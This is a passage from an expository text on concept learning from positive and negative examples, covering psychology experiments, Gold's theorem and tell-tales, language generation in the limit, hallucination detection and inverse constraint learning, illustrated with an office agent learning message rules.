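If every possible rule is a candidate, near misses have no advantage, since any label settles only the kind of message it describes. The middle column, which includes the rule that allows everything, assumes only that adding a feature such as approval never makes an allowed message forbidden. Under that assumption, if a message with every feature except approval is forbidden, all messages without approval must be forbidden too. Near misses can therefore remain the most informative negatives when rules contain "or", provided the agent can assume that no feature counts against a message.

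Another remedy is to learn several lists of requirements and allow a message that satisfies any of them. LEX, a program by Mitchell and colleagues that learned when to use different methods of solving integrals, started a new version space whenever a positive example didn't fit the existing one. Bundy and colleagues found this flawed because the new space begins with a general boundary that allows everything, including cases already labeled negative. An office agent built this way could learn from a forbidden message, start a second rule when an allowed message doesn't fit the first, and then send the forbidden message again under the second rule.

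## How people learn from negative instances

Candidate elimination removes every rule that a negative example contradicts, and no others. Psychologists, who usually call negative examples "negative instances", have found that people, by contrast, often miss what such an example rules out, and in other circumstances infer more from it than logic allows.

A fair test of how well people learn from positive and negative examples has to use examples that are equally informative. As the count of eliminated rules showed, one positive example can settle several features at once, while a negative example settles one at most. People could therefore learn less from negatives because those examples carry less information. Carl Hovland addressed this problem in the early 1950s. According to the Psychology Wiki, he showed in 1952 that a hypothetical decoding machine could solve concept-learning problems,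 and supplied a notation and an analysis that other researchers widely adopted. Hovland and Weiss (1953) then compared positive and negative examples that carried equal information, and found that people still did worse with the negatives.

### Equal information, unequal results

Denny and Benjafield (1969), in *Concept identification strategies used for positive and negative instances*, looked for the reason. The concept was any row of letters that contained A, D, E and G. Two groups of 15 students first saw the full row from A to H, labeled as an example of the concept. The positive group then saw four more examples, each without one of the unnecessary letters B, C, F and H. The negative group saw four non-examples, each a near miss without one of the required letters. In both groups, every row after the first showed whether one particular letter was required.

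At the end, the students judged whether each letter belonged to the concept. The positive group got an average of 7.3 out of eight letters right, and the negative group got 2.7.

Neither lesson proves the status of all eight letters. The positive examples prove that B, C, F and H are unnecessary but leave open whether A, D, E and G are required. The negative examples prove that A, D, E and G are required but leave the other four open. A student who claimed only what the examples proved would have scored four in either group. To score eight, the positive group had to assume that every letter still in doubt was required, while the negative group had to assume that none was. Some of the gap between the groups may exist because one assumption comes more naturally than the other.

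The assumption can't explain scores close to zero, though, because students with those scores also got the settled letters wrong. Denny and Benjafield interviewed everyone afterwards, with the rows and the student's own answers in front of them, and found that students repeatedly inferred that a letter missing from a row isn't part of the concept. That inference is correct for a positive example but backwards for a negative one. Of the 27 students who drew conclusions from missing letters, 23 reasoned this way. They were all 14 in the positive group, who did well, and nine of the 13 in the negative group, who did badly. The other four made the correct inference and also did well.

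### Memory, logic and habit

The experiment also counts against two older explanations of why negative examples are harder to learn from. Glanzer, Huttenlocher and Clark suggested in 1963 that negatives put a different load on memory. But Denny and Benjafield left the earlier rows in view and had students write down their conclusions after each one, so there was little to remember. Huttenlocher proposed in 1962 that some negative problems take more steps of reasoning. But both lessons took the same number of steps, and students who reasoned correctly from negatives scored about as well as those who reasoned correctly from positives. The result shows that negatives can be hard even when there is little to remember and no extra steps, but with 15 people in a group, it doesn't rule out that memory and extra steps sometimes matter.

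Extra steps probably matter when a negative example has several differences. The learner must then conclude that this feature *or* that one is required, and remember both possibilities until another example resolves the question. *Effects of some sequential manipulations of relevant and irrelevant stimulus dimensions* (1966) varied how many features changed from one training case to the next. In an alternating series, people made fewer errors when one feature changed than when three did. In a constant series, they did better with three changes than with one. Counting the rules each case eliminates would lead one to expect both results if the alternating cases switched between categories and the constant ones did not, because a changed label is most informative when few features change and an unchanged label is most informative when many do.

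Habit is a plausible reason why people would prefer an inference that fails on negatives. Negative examples are common, but most are not very informative. If one thing in a hundred is purple, learning that an unknown object is purple eliminates 99% of the candidates, while learning that it isn't eliminates only 1%. Woolum tested this with sentences about an invented noun, "A TOSOY is ___" and "A TOSOY is not ___", using the same adjectives in both. The positive sentences were generally more informative, and there was some evidence that the gap was wider for infrequent adjectives. People who learn mostly from positive cases would get used to treating whatever is missing from an example as unnecessary, which is correct for positive cases.

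If habit is the cause, practice should help. In *Concept formation by kindergarten children in a card sorting task*, children first worked on problems that gave them two positive examples. They solved few of these at first, but once they had mastered two sets, they quickly mastered problems with one positive and one negative example. By then they had also had plenty of practice with the cards, so a new skill with negative examples may not explain their improvement.

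The disadvantage of negative examples also depends on the kind of rule. When a rule requires several features together, allowed cases resemble each other because they share all of those features, while forbidden cases can fail in many different ways. When a rule requires any one of several features, the forbidden cases resemble each other because they all lack every one of those features. For example, if a company allows any message that is public *or* approved, every forbidden message is neither. A forbidden message then shows that none of its features is enough for permission, while an allowed message shows only that at least one of its features is enough.

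Curley (1980), in *The Effect of Varying Proportions of Positive and Negative Instances*, reviews research on when negative instances help people learn. Bourne and Guy suggested in 1968 that people learn faster from whichever set of instances, positive or negative, is more uniform. Bourne and Dominowski concluded in 1972 that positive instances seemed more effective for simple "and" rules, and a mixture of both more useful for complex concepts.

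### Changing one feature at a time

People do better with negative examples if they can arrange to get only near misses. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956, reissued 2017), Bruner, Goodnow and Austin studied people who chose their own examples. Many later researchers adapted the task, which McGlynn describes in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*. The experimenter lays out cards that vary in attributes such as shape and color, secretly picks a rule such as "red triangle", and points to one card that fits it. The person then selects more cards, and the experimenter says whether each one fits the rule.

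Bruner's set had 81 cards, which varied in four attributes, each with three values. A rule that joins values with "and" can fix each attribute at one of its three values or ignore it. This gives 4⁴ = 256 rules, or 255 without the one that ignores everything. Nobody can keep track of that many. The first positive card leaves only 15, since it shows the one value the rule could require for each attribute, but even 15 are a lot to remember.

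One strategy avoids the list. The person keeps the first positive card as a reference and selects a card that differs from it in a single attribute. Suppose the reference card shows two red circles inside one border, and the person selects two green circles inside one border. If the new card also satisfies the rule, color doesn't matter, and if it fails, the rule requires red. Three more cards, one for each remaining attribute, are enough to identify the rule. The person has to remember only the reference card and which attributes the answers have settled.

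With this strategy, a negative answer is as informative as a positive one, and neither requires reasoning with "or". It is also safer than changing three attributes at once, which settles all three only if the answer is "yes". Bruner and colleagues were interested in how strategies held up under increasing mental strain. They thought reducing that strain was a greater problem for people working from memory than for people who could see the cards.

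This success is consistent with the failures in the letter task. A person who changes the color to see whether it matters already knows what they are testing. The students in the letter task received rows that someone else had chosen, and most of the negative group misunderstood their purpose.

### Fewer mistaken acceptances in the classroom

Laboratory studies often measure how many people work out the rule, or how fast. Teachers also care about which mistakes their students later make. According to Curley, Smoke concluded in 1933 that negative examples may not speed up learning but tend to make it more accurate, especially for difficult concepts. Smoke's students made fewer "snap judgements" when given a mix of positive and negative examples.

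Markle and Tiemann later distinguished the roles of the two kinds of example. Well-chosen positives discourage students from defining a concept too narrowly, and well-chosen negatives discourage them from defining it too broadly. Winston's program uses positive and negative examples in the same way.

Several of the studies in Curley's review support the second half of that claim. Shumway taught mathematical concepts to eighth graders and found that those who saw about equal numbers of positive and negative examples overextended the concepts less than those who saw only positives. Swanson found the same with sixth graders who learned "population", "habitat" and "community" from examples without a definition. When Swanson repeated the study and gave the definitions, the advantage disappeared, and the students who had seen only positives knew the definitions better. Feldman's studies of geometric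 symmetry had less consistent results. Curley called the research mixed overall, but concluded that a mix of positives and negatives is better when students get no definition, and that the choice of examples matters less when they do.

Some researchers also controlled how the negatives related to the positives. Tennyson, Wooley and Merrill taught with matched pairs of positives and negatives in 1972, and Curley reports that their students tended to overextend concepts less. Tennyson (1973), in *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, gave 260 seventh graders lessons on adverbs that related positives to negatives by their irrelevant features and by the difficulty of the sentences. Such control makes sense because students learn nothing about adverbs from a word that merely looks out of place.

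### When a negative example widens a rule

Negative examples can widen a rule as well as narrow it. Kalish and Lawson (2007), in *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation*, found that both children and adults were more willing to extend a property from one case to another when they also learned of a contrasting case that lacked it. For example, people told that a wolf has "bunit" ears were more confident that another wolf has them too if they had also heard that a lion has a different kind of ears.

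Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, examined how far this effect reaches. They told 175 Belgian students, for example, that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain, and asked how likely it was that other sounds do the same. Across topics like this, students put the chance at 35% for items in a different branch of the same broad category, such as Nirvana's music. The estimate was 54% among other students who were also told of a distant negative example, such as the sound of a falling rock, which doesn't elicit alpha waves.

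The students also wrote down a rule to explain what they had been told. Those who saw the distant negative shifted toward "all music", the widest rule that still excluded it. A closer negative, Metallica, made students shift from "only Mozart" to "classical music". It didn't raise their estimates for Bach, but these were already high, at about 72% across all conditions.

In a second experiment, 79 students were more willing to attribute a property of dogs to donkeys after learning that magpies lack it. Before the negative example, rules about a whole class of animals, such as mammals, outnumbered narrower rules by about two to one. The negative example raised the ratio to six to one.

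Voorspoels and colleagues used a small model to show that elimination alone can't produce this increase. The model contains 100 sounds, including 50 that are music, and 10 of those 50 are classical. The table gives the model's rounded probability for each rule, first after the fact about Mozart and then after the fact about the rock, under three assumptions about how someone came to mention the rock.

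| Sounds with the property | After Mozart | Rock drawn at random from all sounds | Rock drawn at random from sounds without the property | Rock chosen to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Mozart's music | 13% | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| Classical music | 38% | 43% | 32% | 24% |
| All music | 38% | 43% | 58% | 70% |
| All sounds | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Chance that Nirvana's music has it* | *51%* | *43%* | *58%* | *70%* |

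If the rock is a random fact, it only eliminates "all sounds", so the rule is less likely to include Nirvana. The result changes if someone deliberately gave the rock as a negative example, chosen at random from the sounds outside the rule. Ninety sounds are outside classical music, but only 50 are outside music altogether. The rock therefore had a 1 in 90 chance of being picked if the rule is "classical music" and 1 in 50 if it is "all music", which makes "all music" 1.8 times as probable as "classical music".

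The effect is stronger when the speaker is helpful. Someone who wanted to convey "classical music" would have used Metallica as the negative example, so choosing a rock instead suggests that Metallica falls inside the boundary. The version of the model that assumes a helpful speaker came closest to matching how much people's estimates rose.

The third experiment tested the assumption directly on 200 American adults recruited online. Half were told that people in an earlier study had judged the negative example helpful. The others thought they were picking it from 49 face-down cards, but every card would have given them the same fact. Only the first group extended the property more widely after the negative example. Voorspoels and colleagues also gave the two groups different practice and filler questions to make each story believable, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the story.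 Still, both differences concerned how the facts had been selected, and the facts in the key questions were identical.

Assumptions about the speaker can explain why people generalize further than the evidence requires. They explain the errors in the letter task less well, because a student who trusted the experimenter to be helpful had good reason to think that the one missing letter caused the rejection.

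### Writing examples for people

Readers are likely to infer something from a writer's choice of examples. Suppose a manager tells a new employee that they may send a public document to a colleague with approval, and that they must not send a confidential document to a stranger without approval. Logically, the second example shows only that the rule requires at least one of three things: a public document, a colleague as recipient, or approval. But the employee may reason that the manager would have mentioned a milder offense if milder offenses were also forbidden, and so conclude that a public document can go to a stranger. An extreme example chosen for emphasis can make the rule look more permissive than it is. The effect may be weaker in an office than in the experiments, which used familiar, nested categories, such as classical music within music. Voorspoels and colleagues leave open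 how much the assumption that examples are chosen to be helpful matters in less familiar subjects.

A near miss avoids that impression, but the letter task shows that readers can still draw the opposite conclusion from it. It is safer to put the near miss directly beside the allowed case and say what the difference means, as in "This message is forbidden because it lacks approval." Questions can serve the same purpose. In three of the studies Curley reviews, students who already had a definition benefited when the examples came with questions about the relevant features.

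The writer should also say where the examples came from. If a manager copies ten forbidden messages from last year's incident log, a reader who doesn't know their source may wrongly assume the manager chose them to mark a boundary, and treat the mildest as the point where the prohibition begins.

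## What can be learned from positive examples alone

Many learners get no negative examples. An office log, for instance, may contain only messages that people were allowed to send. A learner with such a log can discover that its rule is too narrow, because it will eventually meet a permitted message that the rule excludes. But if its rule is too broad, every permitted message fits, so no positive example will reveal the mistake.

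Suppose the company's rule is again that the recipient must be a colleague and a manager must approve the message, but this time the agent sees only allowed messages. After it sees one with a confidential attachment, four possible lists of requirements remain: "inside and approved", "inside", "approved" and the empty list. More allowed messages can't eliminate any of these, because every message that meets the longest list also meets the other three.

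The agent can still get the rule right by always acting on the narrowest list that fits the examples so far, which candidate elimination stores in S. Once that list is correct, the agent won't need to change it again, though it will never have proof that the list is correct. This strategy works because one of the remaining lists is always the narrowest. For some other hypothesis spaces, no strategy works with positive examples alone.

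### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967, in a study of how a learner might acquire a language. He treated a language as a set of sentences, so it is a concept whose cases are sentences. Johnson (2004), *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the model and its two kinds of lesson. A *text* contains only positive examples, in any order and with any number of repeats, but it must include every case the concept covers. An *informant* supplies both positive and negative examples, with labels.

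After each example, the learner names a rule, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It *identifies the rule in the limit* if it eventually names the correct rule and never changes its guess after that. It must do this whatever order the examples come in, but it doesn't have to know when its guess has become final.

Suppose the company's rule depends only on how many recipients a message has. It may allow at most one, at most two, at most three and so on. As long as there is some limit, the agent can learn it from a text by guessing the largest number it has seen so far, which is correct once a message of the maximum size appears. If the company might also have no limit, no learner can identify every rule in this larger class from text.

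To prove it, take any learner and show it messages with one recipient until it guesses "at most one". Then add messages with two recipients, and continue with ones and twos until it guesses "at most two". Then add threes, and so on. There are two possible outcomes:

- The learner gets stuck. If it never guesses "at most seven", for example, it goes on seeing messages with one to seven recipients forever. These form a complete text for "at most seven", so the learner has failed to identify that rule.
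- The learner passes every stage. The messages then include every number of recipients, so they form a complete text for "no limit". But the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times and never settled on that rule.

Gold's own version applies to any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Every such class contains a sequence of rules like the recipient limits, and a learner that fails on part of a class also fails on the whole. The theorem therefore applies even to the regular languages, which are simple enough for a machine with a fixed amount of memory to recognize.

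### What a forbidden case adds

With an informant, the recipient problem becomes easy. The agent guesses "no limit" until it sees a forbidden message. From then on, it guesses the largest number of recipients it has seen in an allowed message.

An agent can learn a company's limit on recipients from allowed messages and a single forbidden one, which doesn't have to be a near miss. If the company forbids a message to 10,000 people, some limit must exist, and allowed messages will eventually show what it is. A near miss works faster, because if the company allows a message to 50 people and forbids one to 51, the agent knows at once that the limit is 50.

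*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates Gold's result that a learner with an informant, which labels cases as positive or negative, can identify any countable class, meaning one whose rules could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner guesses the first rule on the list that fits every label so far. Each wrong rule before the true one mislabels some case, and the informant eventually gives the correct label for that case. Only finitely many rules come before the true one, so the learner reaches it and stays there. With a text, which gives only positive examples, the same learner would get stuck at the first overly broad rule listed before the true one, because no positive example would contradict it.

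### Tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from text. Every rule in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of cases that the rule covers but that no narrower rule in the class covers in full. A narrower rule covers some of the same cases and no others.

A single message with seven recipients is a tell-tale for the rule "at most seven", because every lower limit excludes it. The rule "no limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of messages also fits a narrower rule. If the most recipients on any message in the set is 40, for example, "at most 40" covers the whole set.

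If every rule has a tell-tale, the learner can use a numbered list again, this time guessing the first rule that fits all the examples and whose tell-tale it has seen in full. If a rule covers everything the true rule covers and more, at least one case in its tell-tale lies outside the true rule. That case never appears in the text, so the learner never guesses the broader rule.

A tell-tale isn't a teaching set, because it leaves broader rules in the version space. A message with seven recipients fits "at most eight" as well as "at most seven". The learner gets the right answer only because it won't guess "at most eight" until it sees a message with eight recipients. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) connects such conditions to research on machine teaching, which studies how small a teaching set can be.

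Every finite class of rules has tell-tales, because for each narrower rule one can pick a case that it excludes. But the learner may still have to wait indefinitely to be sure of the rule. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) give an example with two rules, one allowing all strings of characters and the other only strings of even length. The learner can keep guessing "even" until a string of odd length appears, but no fixed number of examples guarantees that the guess is right, because the next string could be odd.

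Li and colleagues study a signal between a text and an informant. The learner sees pairs of cases and knows that exactly one of each pair is positive, but not which one. These are like unlabelled near-miss pairs, except that the two cases needn't resemble each other. When all the data are correct, the missing labels make learning harder. Suppose one rule covers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and another covers b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. A single positive example shows which rule is right, but the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂} and so on fit both rules, however many the learner sees.

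Pairs can still be better than positive examples alone when the data contain mistakes. Suppose an agent may write to every address in an endless directory except one. If a list of permitted addresses may contain one error, it could include every address no matter which one is forbidden, so the agent can't tell which is off limits. In a stream of pairs, every correct pair includes the forbidden address, and a mistaken pair stands out because it lacks that address.

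### The debate over child language

Gold's theorem became famous in psychology because children seem to learn language from something like positive examples alone. A child learning English could settle on a broader language that also includes sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy", and no correct English sentence would contradict it. Yet children don't end up speaking such languages. Many researchers inferred that innate knowledge limits which languages children consider.

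The inference depends on children getting no useful negative examples, which is disputed. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites Marcus (1993), who argued that children learn from positive examples alone, and Chouinard and Clark (2003), who argued that parents do provide negative examples in conversation.

Johnson finds that researchers on both sides have misread the theorem. Some took it to mean that natural languages are too complex to learn, but whether a class of languages can be learned depends on how the languages in it relate to each other. The complexity of a single language is irrelevant, since a learner that always guesses English identifies English. An infinite class of languages that share no sentences is easy to learn, because a single sentence identifies the language. Other researchers thought that the theorem applied only to an unbiased learner that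 tests every possible grammar, but it covers all learners, including those with preferences, shortcuts and limited memory.

For the same reason, the theorem still applies to a learner who treats absence as evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed that children predict what adults will say and learn from failed predictions. Such a child might drop a rule that predicts sentences nobody ever utters. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem covers this child too. However many examples the child waits for, there is some text in which the decisive sentence comes later. Johnson accepts, though, that evidence from absence could solve the problem real children face, since their parents don't arrange sentences to mislead them.

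Johnson's main objection to drawing conclusions about innateness also rests on this difference between real children and Gold's learners. Gold's learner must succeed on every text, however strange, but has unlimited time. A child needs to succeed only in normal surroundings, and only in learning a language close enough to the one adults speak, but must do so within a few years. By one estimate that Johnson cites, children need about 4.3 million sentences. Success by one standard doesn't imply success by the other. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which causes no problems for people who use calculators.

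The objection undermines the argument for innate knowledge, but the theorem still limits what anyone can guarantee about a learner. A guarantee for a class without tell-tales requires something besides positive examples, such as an assumption about where the examples come from.

### Learning from what is missing

If examples come at random from the cases that a rule covers, absence becomes evidence that one can measure. Let |*h*| be the number of cases covered by a rule *h*. If each case is equally likely, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/|*h*|. The chance of drawing a particular sequence of *n* examples, each independent of the others, is therefore

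(1/|*h*|)ⁿ = |*h*|⁻ⁿ,

as long as *h* covers them all. Otherwise, it is zero. This is the *size principle*. Among rules that fit the examples, narrower rules make those examples more probable, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this inference with a number game. People see a few numbers between 1 and 100, such as 60, 80, 10 and 30, that satisfy a hidden rule.

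| Rule | Numbers covered | Chance of this sequence | Compared with "multiples of 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 10, 30, 60 and 80 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 39 times as high |
| Multiples of 10 except 20 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 | 1.5 times as high |
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | The same |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 625 times lower |
| All numbers | 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 10,000 times lower |

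The four examples favor "multiples of 10" over "even numbers" by 5⁴ = 625 to one, even though no one has said that 22 or 48 breaks the rule. If all even numbers were allowed, four chosen at random would be very unlikely to all be multiples of 10. A single example, 60, would favor the narrower rule by only five to one.

The first two rows show why the size principle isn't enough by itself. It favors a rule that covers only the numbers already seen, so a learner that followed it strictly would never generalize. The learner also has to consider how plausible each rule was before the examples, and multiply that by the probability of the examples under that rule. "Multiples of 10 except 20" is an odd rule, so a modest preference for natural rules outweighs its 1.5-fold advantage. "Even numbers" would have to start out 625 times as plausible as "multiples of 10" to end up equally probable.

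In the model by Voorspoels and colleagues, the same reasoning made a random *negative* example favor the rule with fewer cases outside it. The size principle shares that model's weakness, since both depend on how the examples were selected. If a person picks four multiples of 10 in advance and then asks whether each satisfies the rule, the answer will be "yes" under either rule. The four answers then give no evidence about which rule is right, and the factor of 625 falls to one.

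Office logs can easily mislead an agent in this way. Half of the eight kinds of message in the office example have a manager's approval. If an agent sees ten allowed messages, all approved, the size principle favors "approved" over the empty list by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to one. But if someone exported the log from a folder of approved messages, the agent would have seen only those whatever the rule was. Ten copies of one newsletter would also be misleading, because they aren't independent draws.

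Some cases may also be much less likely than others. If the company allows messages to outsiders but staff send only one in every thousand to an outsider, a log of 100 messages has about a 90% chance of containing no messages to outsiders. Their absence is then only 1.1 times as likely under a ban as without one. The same caution applies to constraints inferred from what a demonstrator avoids.

Drawing examples at random doesn't remove the limit set by Gold's theorem either. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, build on a result Angluin published in 1988. If a class isn't identifiable from text, then for any learner there is a rule in the class, and a way of drawing random examples from it, that gives the learner at least a one-in-three chance of never settling on the right answer. The size principle avoids this only by assuming that the learner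 knows how likely each permitted case is. An agent that doesn't know this can't easily tell whether a company limits messages to 50 recipients or allows larger messages but sends them extremely rarely.

### Generating without identifying

An agent that only has to send permitted messages may not need to identify the rule, because it can avoid sending doubtful ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan study a learner that sees a text and must eventually produce only new cases that the true rule covers. They prove this is possible for every countable class of rules, as long as each rule covers infinitely many cases, so the learner never runs out of new ones.

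In one of their examples, the rule allows a sequence of evenly spaced integers that either starts at some number and continues upward or extends forever in both directions. The learner can't identify the sequence, for much the same reason as with the recipient limits, because it might always start lower than the learner has seen. But a learner that has seen 3 and 5 can safely produce 7, 9, 11 and so on, because every such sequence that contains 3 and 5 also contains these numbers.

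Their general method again uses a numbered list of rules, and the learner considers one more rule at each step. It discards any rule that excludes an example. It then looks for *critical* rules. A rule is critical if every case it covers is also covered by every surviving rule before it, so each critical rule is at least as narrow as the previous one. Eventually, the learner has discarded every rule before the true one that excludes a permitted case, and the true rule becomes critical and remains so. From then on, the last critical rule considered so far is at least as narrow as the true rule, so any new case it covers is permitted. The learner never finds out which critical rule is the true one.

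The learner may lose breadth, because it can draw on ever narrower parts of the concept. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme example of a language model that only outputs "I am a language model", which makes no false statements but is useless. They prove that if a class isn't identifiable from text, no model that writes one token at a time can learn to produce every permitted case and nothing else. This is because anything such a model couldn't produce would have to be forbidden, so the model would supply the missing negatives. A learner given labeled negatives as well as positives can achieve full breadth for every countable class.

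Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei, using positive examples alone, covers at least half of the permitted cases over time, for any countable class. None of these guarantees makes the task practical. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Generation* that even some simple classes can require a number of examples that exceeds any computable bound.

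### Detecting invalid outputs

Checking a model's outputs for invalid statements is harder than producing valid ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a detector that receives a text of valid statements and can query whether a given model can produce any particular statement. The detector must eventually decide correctly whether the model can produce anything invalid. The paper proves that this is possible for a class if and only if the class is identifiable from text.

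In one half of the proof, a detector that can identify the rule searches all possible statements for one that the model can produce but the rule excludes. The other half uses a detector to identify the rule. The learner treats each candidate rule as a model whose outputs are the cases the rule covers. Examples from the text eliminate the candidates that exclude something valid, and the detector eliminates those that include something invalid. The first candidate that survives both tests is the true rule.

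Suppose the company wants to check an agent that will write to any number of people. The agent is faulty if and only if there is a limit on recipients. A detector given only allowed messages can't determine whether there is a limit, for the same reason that no learner could.

With an informant, detection is simple for any countable class. The detector checks whether the model can produce any statement labeled invalid and, if so, raises an alarm, which is always correct. If the model has a fault, the informant eventually labels a statement that exposes it. But the detector can never confirm that a model is faultless, because the next label might reveal a problem. A negative example is also useful only if the model can produce it, so a list of absurd statements that no model would make could delay detection for a long time.

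Karbasi and colleagues see the result as support for training models with human feedback. It supports using negative examples, but the guarantee assumes that every possible statement eventually gets a correct label, and human reviewers will label only a small fraction of them.

### Incomplete lists of forbidden cases

Developers often have separate examples of good and harmful outputs. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that sees both. It must produce new outputs that are in the wanted set but not the harmful one, and stop if only finitely many such outputs exist. They conclude that this is at least as hard as identification, and impossible in general, even though the learner eventually sees every harmful output.

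An output labeled "wanted" can still be harmful, so these outputs can't serve as examples of what is harmless. The learner has only positive examples of harm and therefore faces Gold's problem again for the concept "harmful".

Suppose people want an agent to write to everyone in an endless staff directory. The company forbids all messages to outsiders, and has also blocked either the first *n* names in the directory or every name. The agent learns about blocked names one at a time. Whenever it writes to a colleague who still seems safe to contact, the company reveals that the block extends at least that far. If the agent eventually gives up, it may have done so too soon, because the block may stop there. If it never gives up, it may have been wrong to continue, because the company may have blocked everyone.

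A partial set of negatives adds nothing to a learner's power on the hardest classes, but it can on others. Anastasopoulos and colleagues infer that it adds nothing in general, yet in the recipient example, where "allowed" really did mean allowed, one forbidden message was enough.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also describe cases in which safe generation is possible. If only finitely many wanted outputs are harmful, the learner will eventually have seen all of the harmful ones and can avoid them. Safe generation is also possible if every combination of a candidate wanted set and a candidate harmful set leaves infinitely many safe outputs. The learner can then guess narrowly about what people want and broadly about what is harmful, and still have something left to produce. Without that guarantee, the same caution can rule out every output even when safe ones exist, which is why they warn that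 an overly broad definition of harm can make the problem unsolvable.

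## Inferring prohibitions from what a demonstrator avoids

Positive examples reveal more when the learner also knows what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Suppose a company wants documents sent as quickly as possible, but an agent sees in its log that staff wait an hour for a manager's approval before sending each one. Since skipping the approval would have saved that hour, the agent can infer that a rule stopped them from doing so. Sending a document without approval then becomes an implied negative example. It is also a near miss, because it differs from what the staff did only in lacking approval.

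This is the idea behind inverse constraint learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using demonstrations of experts' behavior to infer the constraints they obey. Ordinary planning works out what to do from a goal and some constraints, whereas inverse constraint learning works out the constraints from the goal and the behavior. The goal is usually a reward, a number that scores each course of action, such as the negative of the distance traveled.

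### From a detour to a constraint

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, developed an early method of this kind for robots. If a demonstrator always takes the most efficient route that obeys the rules, any more efficient route to the same goal must break a rule. Their program generates many such routes that the robot could physically follow. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of forbidden cells that includes no cell from a demonstrated route and at least one from every generated route. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language into robot movements, uses the same idea. It simulates random movements and treats those that are more efficient than the demonstration as violations.

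But the absence of a route is good evidence only if the demonstrator would probably have taken it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, turned this into a calculation. They assume that demonstrators favor routes with a high reward but don't always choose the best one. If *C* is the set of forbidden states and actions, an allowed route has the probability

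P(route | *C*) = eᴿ / Z(*C*),

where R is the route's reward and Z(*C*) is the sum of eᴿ over all the routes that *C* allows. A forbidden route has a probability of zero.

A robot on a grid with two rows of three squares has to get from the bottom-left square to the bottom-right one and loses a point for each move. A known wall separates the two middle squares, so there are only two routes without backtracking. The bottom row takes two moves, and the detour through the top row takes four. Without any constraint, the probability of the detour is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 12%. If the bottom middle square is forbidden, the detour is certain. One detour therefore favors the constraint by about 8 to 1, and three independent detours favor it by about 590 to 1. As with the size principle, what is absent from the examples counts as evidence, but here the strength of that evidence depends on the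 reward.

The most likely constraint is the one that rules out the routes an unconstrained agent would take most often, without ruling out any demonstration. With no other restriction, the best fit would forbid everything the demonstrator never did. Scobee and Sastry's program avoids this by adding one constraint at a time. Each time, it forbids the state, action or feature whose removal eliminates the most remaining probability, and it stops when another constraint would improve the fit too little. Haussler's method for building a short list of requirements is similar.

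The researchers first estimated the reward from walks across the empty space, then tried the program on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program detected the obstacle, but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. It also requires every demonstration to obey the rules, since a single violation of a rule would stop the program from learning it.

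Later methods often represent the constraint with a neural network. As Liu and colleagues explain, these methods train an agent to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, compare its behavior with the expert's, and forbid places that only the agent visits. They repeat this until the agent behaves like the expert.

### What a detour leaves open

A demonstrator's behavior provides little evidence about rules that it had no reason to break. Scobee and Sastry also tested their program on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, with 100 demonstrations of a robot traveling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The program never identified the rule against diagonal moves up and to the left, because the robot would hardly ever have made one anyway. Likewise, an agent can't learn from an office log not to send the payroll to a newspaper if doing so would never have helped staff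 with their work. The agent may then get a new task for which sending the payroll there would help.

Several constraints can also explain the same detour. Suppose the robot's short route is a corridor with five squares between the start and the goal. Forbidding one or more of them would explain the detour, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 explanations. The implied negative is therefore a far miss in Bundy and colleagues' sense. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) treats a state as guaranteed unsafe only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations forbids it, so no square in the corridor qualifies.

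Other tasks can narrow down the explanations. If the robot passes through the first four squares on another errand, the fifth must be the forbidden one. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) combines tasks by looking for one constraint that explains the expert's behavior in all of them. Some methods also choose the demonstrator's next task, as in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025).

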